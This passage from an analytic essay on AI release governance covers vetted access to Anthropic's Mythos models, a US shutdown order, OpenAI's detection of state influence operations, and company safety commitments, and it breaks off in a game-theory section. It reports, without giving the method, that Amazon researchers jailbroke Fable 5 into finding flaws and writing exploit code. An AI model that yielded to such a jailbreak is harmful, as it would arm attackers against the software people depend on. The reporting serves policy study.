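The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. It used ChatGPT to polish the English and to write to editors. A classifier could hardly have flagged these requests, because the deception was in the bylines and many honest writers ask for help with essays on the conflict between the United States and Iran. Linvill thought the help mattered because a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would print.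 The group also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed.

The case is good evidence that a provider can find misuse that looks harmless one request at a time, but weaker evidence that providers find it quickly. The Iranian articles had been appearing since July 2025, about fifteen months before the announcement, although OpenAI may have been watching the accounts for part of that time. Both groups had used VPNs. So had another group that OpenAI banned in August, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that this group was promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

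OpenAI had by then exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, or about one a month. Nobody knows how many it missed, so the 30 could be most of the total or a small fraction. The sample is probably biased towards careless operators. A group that used ChatGPT only to tidy a few paragraphs would have been much harder to spot, and OpenAI would not have seen a group that wrote its reports with an open-weight model on its own computers.

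Losing ChatGPT deprived the Russian operators of little more than help with routine writing. Publicity may have hurt both groups more than losing access did. The Middle East Monitor, which had published work by several of the fake journalists, took down their author pages. For propaganda, the main benefit of a monitored service may be that it lets investigators discover and expose a campaign that could have run without the model.

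### Project Glasswing

Vetted access puts the main check before people can use the model, whereas monitoring begins only afterwards. Anthropic chose vetted access in April 2026 for Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws. The company was in talks with US officials about the model, but it made its own decision to restrict access and chose the partners itself.

At the launch, Anthropic gave access to Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, Amazon's cloud division, Google, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase, the network equipment makers Broadcom and Cisco, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. These partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own code and staging mock attacks to find weak points. Maintainers of open-source software could apply to join. Once the free credits ran out, the price would be $25 per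 million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project from roughly 50 organisations to about 200. The new ones were based in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Without this condition, an intruder in a partner's network might be able to use the model too.

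Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools like this, but it had given access to perhaps one in a thousand. It also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, so it had limited time to add more partners.

The public had to wait nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced to use a model of that level. On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had a wide safety margin, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic could control access this way only because it kept the model's weights.

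### The order of 12 June

Three days later, Anthropic received a US export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone but kept its other models available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known case of the United States using its export-control powers in this way.

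Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complaining that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major backer of Anthropic. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. It reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave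 attackers nothing they could not already get from other models.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works at the security company Corridor, reached a similar view. Stamos reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes him saying that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the order had "any factual basis". He added that this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if the administration wanted to beat China.

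Stamos is persuasive about the flaws in Amazon's report, but the government could still have worried that the same method would unlock something worse. It may not have known for a few days whether it would. A short suspension while experts checked would have been easier to defend than one of nearly three weeks. The evidence Anthropic has published indicates that the experts found nothing worse.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that defend networks or run infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline until later. This order makes sense if officials had more confidence in a short list of known users than in safeguards against unknown ones.

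The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. Glasswing's foreign partners, and some of the American ones, were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended.

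Because both models ran as closed services, Anthropic was able to switch them off worldwide on a Friday evening. The shutdown also cut off every defender who relied on them.

### Customers the government approved

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials had not yet worked out the details when OpenAI finished its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited Sol to customers that the administration had approved. There were roughly 20 of them, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), and OpenAI did not name them.

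OpenAI said that Sol did not cross its own risk threshold and was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks. It gave some safety reasons for a phased release, above all uncertainty about what people might do by combining the model with other tools. But it also said that government approval of customers should not become "the long-term default", and it hoped to widen access within weeks. Two weeks earlier the government had forced a competitor's newest models offline, so OpenAI had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. Sol is therefore poor evidence of how far companies will restrain themselves. Project Glasswing is much better evidence, because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview two months before the executive order.

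Government selection continued after Sol. In September, companies were competing for places in a White House "trusted partner" programme, whose members get the most advanced models before the public does. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that nobody outside the administration had a clear view of the programme.

Anthropic meanwhile widened its own scheme. On 6 October it opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, and security teams could apply for the one that suited their work. Glasswing's members moved into one of these levels. In November, before pausing general releases of new frontier models later that month, Anthropic also offered Mythos 5.2 to biologists who had passed a separate check. The price started at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.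 In seven months, vetted access had grown from a list of chosen partners into a more affordable service that professionals could apply for.

### Who should choose the users?

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected in June that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest model, with no law or oversight behind it. The September confusion supports her objection. A company that doesn't know the criteria cannot tell whether the government turned it down over security or politics, and it has no obvious way to appeal. Anthropic also chose its partners at its own discretion, but it published its main criterion, and most of the first partners were firms whose software much of the world uses.

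Early access also gives the firms that get it an advantage over competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and a small competitor without Mythos Preview could not search for flaws as well as they can. Anthropic can reply that repairs to widely used software protect everyone who runs it, including small businesses outside Glasswing. This is a good argument for giving access to Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, but a weaker one for a bank, whose repairs to its own systems mainly protect itself and its customers.

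Shevlane gives two answers to the complaint that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. The first is that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives nobody a say in what others do. To share control over what others do, governments or independent bodies would have to help set the rules for access. The second is that powerful people often gain most from a freely available technology. He compares it to handcuffs, which would not spread the power to arrest people even if every household had a pair. The comparison suits employee surveillance tools but fits software security less well, because a volunteer who maintains an open-source program could do a great deal with a model that finds the program's flaws.

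Closed models also make outside scrutiny harder, as the researchers who wanted GPT-2's larger versions complained in 2019. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could write a program to examine a model's inner workings and send it to the developer, who would run it and return only the results. Developers could also give trusted researchers deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help others copy the model. By 2026, government testers in the United States and Britain had tested Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic invited security researchers to submit new jailbreaks for review. But much of what the public knows about the results comes from Anthropic, including the report that US government researchers found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

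The June order may have made developers warier of such testing, since a partner's minor finding had led to the shutdown of a major product. As a remedy, Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same. The government would have found the order harder to justify if it had already accepted the scale.

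Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a law under which outside examiners would test the largest models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model only on those grounds, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. This would address much of Trahan's complaint about the June shutdown. It would do less about the trusted-partner list, because rules on whether a company may release a model don't determine which customers should get it first.

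## What have AI researchers agreed to, and have they kept to it?

A company can close a customer's account, but it can't stop another laboratory from publishing a comparable model. Since 2019 researchers and companies have tried to address this through recommendations for authors, principles for companies, licences, a public letter of censure and pledges to governments. Most of these call for assessing risks and recording the results. Very few call for holding a model back, and those that do let the developer decide when that is necessary.

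### Recommendations for authors

After the dispute over GPT-2, some researchers wanted common rules for publishing work that others might misuse. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, a 2021 white paper, makes six recommendations. Researchers should disclose more in their papers about possible harm and make it normal to talk about the consequences of their work. Heads of research groups should review those consequences earlier in a project and commend staff who spot bad ones. Conferences and journals should have reviewers consider consequences and add a separate review process based on a paper's risk.

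These six recommendations were voluntary, and researchers faced no penalty for ignoring them. None directly asks a researcher to withhold anything. An outsider could check whether published papers discussed harm, but not whether a lab director had reviewed a project early or praised anyone for raising a concern.

The project's background material describes several ways to hold work back. A researcher could delay publication until protections are ready, announce a release date so that others can prepare, or wait for an outside event, such as a second group coming close to the same result. The Partnership on AI expected such methods to make misuse harder and delay it, but not to prevent it permanently. It also described how restraint can fail when nobody coordinates it. A competitor might use the delay to launch its own system with no protections, or a student might rebuild the dangerous part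 of a project from the parts judged safe to publish. Something like the student's case had already happened with OpenGPT-2.

According to the same material, AI researchers would find it hard to adopt the computer security practice of warning a product's maker before publicizing a flaw. A convincing fake video deceives human eyesight, which nobody can fix, so researchers would have to warn the people who work on detecting fakes instead. But anyone can claim to do that work, and checking those claims takes effort and invites accusations of gatekeeping.

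The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) held two workshops in May 2020 and sent the project proposals. It suggested that expert panels or fixed measures could help set an acceptable level of risk, and that conferences should keep a record of the papers they reject as too dangerous. It also wanted researchers to publish the results they expected, including social effects, before they began a study. Many psychologists already publish their plans in this way. Publishing expected results in advance may be the most useful of these proposals for delaying misuse, because the model already exists by the time a reviewer reads an ordinary AI paper.

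### Conference rules

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious AI conferences, began requiring a statement of broader impact in every submitted paper. A conference has more leverage than a white paper because researchers' careers depend on getting papers accepted. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute wanted other conferences to do the same, but warned that the statements could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research if researchers wrote them after the work was done, just to satisfy reviewers.

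Checking that a paper included an impact statement was much easier than checking that the statement was honest. Shevlane identifies an incentive to leave out controversial topics, since describing a serious danger gives reviewers a reason to worry about the paper and writing blandly about energy use does not. After a year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that asks authors whether they have discussed possible negative effects.

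Even a strict conference would have trouble keeping a dangerous model out of circulation. Researchers often post their papers on a preprint site around the time they submit them, and Shevlane notes that conferences generally tolerate this. The code, and sometimes the trained model, goes online too. Rejecting the paper months later denies the researchers some prestige, but it can't stop a spammer who has already downloaded the model from using it. Companies can also bypass conferences, as OpenAI did when it announced GPT-2 on its own website.

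These rules probably changed what researchers discuss more than what they release. Shevlane judged in 2022 that, overall, there had been some minor successes in the field but progress had been slow, with resistance from both researchers and the institutions that publish their work.

### The joint principles of 2022

In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which sold access to language models, published best practices for any organisation deploying such models. Anthropic and Google's cloud business, among others, gave statements of support. The companies recommended that providers forbid harmful uses such as spam and fraud, and enforce the ban. They suggested enforcing it with filters, request limits, approval of customers' products and monitoring for unusual activity. They also asked providers to test models for harmful behaviour, document known weaknesses and publish what they learned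 about misuse.

The principles had no deadline, auditor or penalty. An outsider could see whether a company had published rules of use, but not how well it enforced them. At the end of the year OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public without first approving what people would use it for. This didn't break the principles, because they listed approval as only one possible method.

OpenAI has a good record of keeping the promise to report misuse of its models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, lists nine OpenAI reports on malicious use of its models between February 2024 and February 2026. OpenAI gives up little by publishing these reports, and they may improve its reputation, so they don't show whether it would keep a promise that required it to give up more.

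The principles also did not cover whether a company should publish its weights, and the three companies had no way to dissuade anyone who preferred to.

### GPT-4chan

That same month, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, presented GPT-4chan. He made it by further training GPT-J, an open-weight model, on more than three years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for racist abuse. His bots then posted thousands of messages on the board without disclosing that a machine had written them. GPT-J came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Connor Leahy helped found in 2020, a year after he decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2.

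Kilcher, who called the project a prank, also put the weights of GPT-4chan on Hugging Face, where people downloaded them more than a thousand times before the site blocked access. Two Stanford professors, the computer scientist Percy Liang and the political scientist Rob Reich, wrote a statement condemning what he had done, and hundreds of researchers signed it. The signatories accepted that AI had no settled norms for releasing models and that scientists can have good reasons to train one on toxic text, for example to detect it. They objected that Kilcher had used the model on people who hadn't agreed to take part, and had offered it to everyone without a serious purpose or adequate safeguards.

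The statement was meant to mark a limit and did not ask anyone to take specific action. It may have made other researchers more careful, but nobody has measured this. Hugging Face did more than the signatories to restrict access, but it acted too late to contain the model, and copies of the weights remained available on other sites.

Censure can work better when somebody can still stop publication. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites a case from June 2020, when researchers pressed the publisher Springer to withdraw a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Springer did not publish it. The researchers had only one publisher to persuade. Public disapproval also works only on people who care what AI researchers think of them, and most fraudsters, unlike Kilcher, have no reputation in the field to protect.

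### Licences that forbid harmful uses

In July 2022, weeks after the joint principles came out, an international collaboration of researchers called BigScience published BLOOM, a language model about as large as GPT-3. Anyone could download it. The researchers tried to limit misuse through its licence, which forbade 13 kinds of use, including spreading false information to harm others, impersonating people without their consent and giving medical advice. Anyone who passed on the model or an altered version had to impose the same restrictions on the next user.

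Such licences soon became common. About 40,000 collections of software and models carried one by the end of 2023, according to an estimate by Daniel McDuff and colleagues in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI*. Meta's licence for its Llama models also lists forbidden uses.

Unlike the principles and the public statement, a licence can create legal duties. But to enforce a licence, the developer has to learn of a breach, find out who is responsible and sue them in a court with the power to act. If someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, the developer has no records to investigate.

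In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on one of Meta's Llama models, although Meta's rules prohibited military use. Meta replied that the army's use was unauthorised, but it could do little about it because it had no way of taking the model back. The case became known because the researchers had described their work in a published paper, which a criminal group would be unlikely to do. Days after the report, Meta changed its position and made Llama available to American defence agencies.

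Licences work better on businesses. A large company has lawyers who read the terms, and it could lose assets in court, so it may well avoid a forbidden use. A site such as Hugging Face can also cite the licence when it removes a copy that violates it. Licences therefore help against carelessness and dubious commercial products, but much less against deliberate misuse, since somebody willing to commit fraud is unlikely to worry about breaking a licence.

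### What release norms could do against propaganda

In a 2023 study of how propagandists might use language models, Goldstein and colleagues asked whether stricter norms on releasing models would help. They judged each possible defence by whether it was technically feasible, whether people would adopt it, how much good it would do and what harm it might cause.

A norm of restricting model releases is technically feasible, because developers already know how to keep a file private. It could also limit misuse: if every capable model ran as a monitored service, propagandists would have to risk detection or use something weaker. Getting people to adopt the norm is much harder, since it has to reach nearly everyone who can build a useful model, including people who think openness is more responsible. Once one developer publishes a good enough model, every propagandist can have it, however careful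 the other developers are.

The norm would also have the drawbacks critics saw in staged release and closed services, which limit academic research and give a few companies more control.

Propaganda is especially hard to limit with a norm of this kind. The Russian and Iranian operators whom OpenAI banned in October 2026 used ChatGPT largely for reports, translation and polishing. Weaker models can do much of that work, so holding back the newest model gives little protection against them. A norm among a few companies could do more to delay the misuse of models to find unknown software flaws, because in April 2026 very few developers had a model as good at this as Mythos Preview.

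### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now known as Z.ai. By February 2025, the American companies Magic and Nvidia and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI had also signed, bringing the total to 20.

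The companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them, including the risk of foreseeable misuse. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk became intolerable, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) goes furthest in its fourth point, which commits a company "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below its threshold. The signatories also promised to protect unreleased weights from intruders and their own staff. Each had to publish a safety framework explaining all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

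The commitments left many decisions to the companies. Each would set its own thresholds, though it was supposed to take advice from outsiders such as its home government. It could change its approach later if it publicly explained why. It also had to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public took part in checking whether it kept its commitments, a requirement it could meet by saying that they took no part.

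At the previous summit, in Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access by late April 2024. Compliance later improved, at least at Anthropic, which let the renamed AI Security Institute attack the safeguards of Fable 5 before its launch in 2026.

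### Who published a framework?

The promise to publish a framework was the easiest to check. When the deadline came, the Midas Project, a campaign group, found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their promises (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Two companies published frameworks that week, but with disclaimers. In *Two more disclaimers from both policies that worry me*, the person who kept the tally asked whether a promise still counts as kept if the company may abandon it when others do worse.

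More companies published safety frameworks later. By late 2025, METR, an independent research group that tests advanced models, listed 12 in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six signatories were listed as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts IBM and Samsung as failures too, bringing the total to eight of 20. On that stricter count, 60% of signatories had kept their simplest promise, which was to publish a safety framework.

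Z.ai and Mistral still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in June 2026, two years after they signed. Mistral told reporters that the institute's approach penalised open models, because businesses that download a model can add whatever safety controls they need. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Mistral also warned against a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. This is a reasonable complaint about the institute's grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no framework. The Seoul text makes no exception for open models, and a developer that cannot recall a model has more reason than most to explain how it decides what is safe to publish.

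The absence of a framework may be less significant for Chinese companies. The index lists government rules that they must follow or expect to follow, and says these may be why they make fewer voluntary promises. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, but they and Z.ai signed a Chinese set of commitments in 2024, which include assessing the risk of abuse in frontier fields. None of the three has published its own framework under the Chinese commitments, so outsiders know little about what they do in practice.

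### Can outsiders tell whether a company complies?

A published framework helps outsiders only if they can test its commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria that they drew partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural because those industries have had decades of practice. But the frameworks' wording was often so vague that a reader couldn't predict what a company would do or check afterwards whether it had kept its promise.

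Outside reviewers would be one remedy, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how they might work. A reviewer would do better to first break each promise down into specific controls, as auditors do in finance, because grading a company directly against a vaguely worded framework leaves too much to interpretation. If a company has promised to protect its weights, one control might be that only named employees can copy them, and another that the system records every attempt. The reviewer could then compare the list of names with the records. However, a company can pass every control if it designs easy ones.

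Most of the evidence so far comes from the companies themselves. For example, the index records that Anthropic has substantially implemented its framework, but cites Anthropic's own survey answers as its source. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the survey. The frameworks also differ in who makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders may overrule the internal group that advises on safety. Under xAI's framework, the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks a test identifies, so a bad result need not stop a release.

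Secrecy makes another agreement nearly impossible to assess. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and worrying new abilities. This could help against offenders who spread their work over several companies' services. The forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had done so or what kind of incident they had reported. Some of this secrecy is sensible because the details could help attackers.

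### The promises that changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. It set levels of model ability and the precautions each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the key sentence, in which Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did.

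Anthropic dropped the fixed trigger in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. An executive told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy instead provides for regular public reports on risk and some outside review of them. A separate appendix on commitments that relate to competitors remained in the July 2026 version.

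The new policy also lets Anthropic consider marginal risk when it decides whether to go ahead, which means comparing its model and precautions with those of its rivals as well as assessing the danger of the model itself. If that comparison plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and the trust that elects most of its members must approve. Considering marginal risk has some merit for misuse, because holding back a model protects nobody if an equally useful one is already on sale. But each company can use the others to justify going ahead, and then none of them would have to stop.

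Many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic has a partial defence, since the Seoul text allows signatories to change their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic did explain its change. But this allowance weakens the commitments, because others can rely very little on a company's promise to stop if it may rewrite its conditions for stopping as it nears them.

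The index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share that view. This leaves their grades open to dispute, but the changes to the pledges are easier to confirm because the companies published the old and new versions.

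A company's promises also don't always predict what it does. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview six weeks after it gave up the pause pledge, and in November 2026 it paused general releases of new frontier models. No agreement required it to do either, so other companies couldn't have counted on this restraint in advance. An agreement is supposed to give them that assurance.

### The White House commitment of 2026

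At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with President Trump. Its four points centre on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. All six had already signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks, so the new document brought in none of the companies that had failed to do so.

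The audits could still be an important addition, since the Seoul text required no outside check. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Two months is too short to judge compliance. The useful test will be whether an auditor ever publicly reports that a company has fallen short, and how the company responds.

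### Physicists and the chain reaction

Scientists in other fields have agreed to hold back dangerous work, with mixed results. The earliest example usually cited is nuclear fission, which German chemists discovered at the end of 1938. The physicist Leo Szilard saw that if a splitting uranium atom released enough neutrons to split others, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb might be possible. In February 1939 he began asking colleagues not to publish measurements of those neutrons. He needed only a handful of laboratories to agree, above all Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris. Spencer Weart told the story in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976).

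Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Joliot-Curie's group did not. It published its discovery of the neutrons in March and an estimate of their number in April. The group was concerned about competitors, and it pointed out that physicists in Washington had already released related findings. The Columbia group then published too, so Szilard's first attempt at secrecy lasted about two months. Within days of the April paper, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about the possibility of nuclear explosives.

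A second attempt, in 1940, went better. With Europe at war, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded the editors of American journals to send him papers on uranium before printing them. If Breit's committee held a paper back, the journal recorded the date it was received and published it after the war, so its authors could still claim credit. The arrangement was voluntary and lasted until official wartime secrecy replaced it. It probably helped to conceal the finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons. German physicists tested impure graphite, rejected it and relied on scarce heavy water, though historians disagree about how much this slowed them.

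Compliance was visible because nearly all physicists published in the same few journals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed that the Americans had a secret fission project, and wrote to Stalin about it.

The April paper told German scientists that a bomb might be worth investigating, but they would still have needed years of work and an industrial programme to build one, whereas someone who downloads a language model's weights has the finished tool. AI companies also don't depend on journals, so no editor can do what Breit's committee did. The war helped Breit persuade people, while AI developers have investors and customers who expect new products.

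### Biologists and recombinant DNA

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that these experiments might produce bacteria that resisted antibiotics, made toxins or carried genes from tumour viruses. The pause lasted about seven months, until some 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace it with safety rules that required stronger physical and biological barriers for riskier experiments.

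Probably dozens of laboratories could do this work, though nobody kept a list, and as far as anyone knows they all complied with the pause. The methods were new, and the specialists knew one another and shared enzymes and bacterial strains. Anybody who broke the pause would have had to publish the results to get credit for them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American biology, made the Asilomar rules a condition of its grants.

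Compliance weakened once the work had commercial value. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work, and the breach became public only months later.

The Berg group was trying to prevent accidents, which limits the comparison with the misuse of language models. The biologists would have been among the first infected, so they had a personal reason to be careful. Better laboratories could also reduce the danger, so the pause had a natural end, whereas no laboratory design will stop a stranger from using a published model for fraud. The biologists of 1974 also had no products on the market, although the insulin case suggests how they might have behaved if they had.

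### Virologists and bird flu

The third pause concerned misuse as well as accidents. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US government advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The Partnership on AI lists the dispute among several showing that biologists still struggle with how to publish dangerous research. On 20 January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, promised to stop such experiments for 60 days. They later extended the pause, which ended on 23 January 2013.

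No signatory has been clearly shown to have broken the pause. The experiments required high-security laboratories, which were scarce, and money from public bodies that could ask grantees about their work. Most of the people able to do the experiments had signed. Scientists in the United States, and others with American funding, had to wait a little longer for new government rules.

The pause stopped new experiments but did not keep the existing results secret. The board changed its mind after seeing revised versions of the two papers, and both appeared in full in the spring and summer of 2012, so anyone could read the method while the pause was still in force. AI developers would be doing something similar if they stopped training new models but published the two that worried people most.

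Flu research is also far easier to monitor than AI research. A virologist needs a high-security laboratory, while the students who built OpenGPT-2 used free computing from Google and needed no one's permission. Training a frontier model now takes a large data centre, which outsiders could in principle monitor, so the few leading companies are more like flu laboratories than other AI developers are. But a company can train a model privately and, once it has the weights, run copies of it in many places. The flu researchers were also not selling the altered virus, so they lost papers and grants by waiting a year, but no customers.

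## Can competing developers hold to a common restraint?

The biologists of 1974 and the flu researchers of 2012 kept to their pauses, but they were few, knew one another and had no products to sell. AI developers are more numerous and compete for customers. One of them might break an agreement because it believes a release is safe when the others do not, or because it shares their worries but fears falling behind. Discussion can settle some disagreements about safety, but competitive pressure is harder to relieve because each company needs some assurance that its rivals will hold back too.

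### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten well-meaning laboratories could each publish the weights of the same dangerous model, and each estimates for itself whether publishing would do more good than harm. Some estimates will be too optimistic, and a single laboratory is enough to make the model public. The most optimistic laboratory therefore decides for everyone, even though it is the one most likely to have underestimated the danger.

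Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

The risk grows quickly with the number of developers. If each of n developers independently has a probability p of releasing the model, each holds back with probability 1 − p, and all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore:

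1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer's chance p of releasing the model is 5%, the chance that at least one of ten developers releases it is about 40%, and with thirty developers it is about 79%. To keep the overall risk at 5% with thirty developers, each developer's chance would have to be below 0.2%. The risk also grows over time. If ten developers each have a 5% chance of releasing the model in any given year, the overall chance reaches the same 79% after three years.

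Real developers' decisions are correlated, since they read the same research and watch one another. If all thirty always made the same choice, the chance of a release would stay at 5%. In a less extreme case, developers are alarmed half the time, when none would release the model, and relaxed the other half, when each independently has a 10% chance of releasing it. Each developer's average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of the thirty releases the model is about 48%, down from 79% if their decisions were fully independent. Talking can also lower a developer's own probability of release, as it did for Connor Leahy, who dropped his plan to publish a copy of GPT-2 after others reasoned with him.

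Dependence between developers' decisions can also raise the risk. A laboratory may be more inclined to release a model when the others hold back, because it would then have the only such model on the market. If no two developers ever chose to release together, the risk with ten developers would be 50% instead of 40%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position pool their evidence before anyone acts. If they can't, each should treat the others' restraint as a sign that their own estimate may be too optimistic, or defer to what the group as a whole would choose. This is good advice for Leahy or a university laboratory. But the majority is sometimes wrong, and a field in which everyone defers to it would hold back some useful work. The advice is also of little use to a company that agrees about the danger but expects to lose money by waiting.

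### The incentive to race

In this hypothetical example, two companies, A and B, can each release a risky model or hold it back. The numbers below are invented. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
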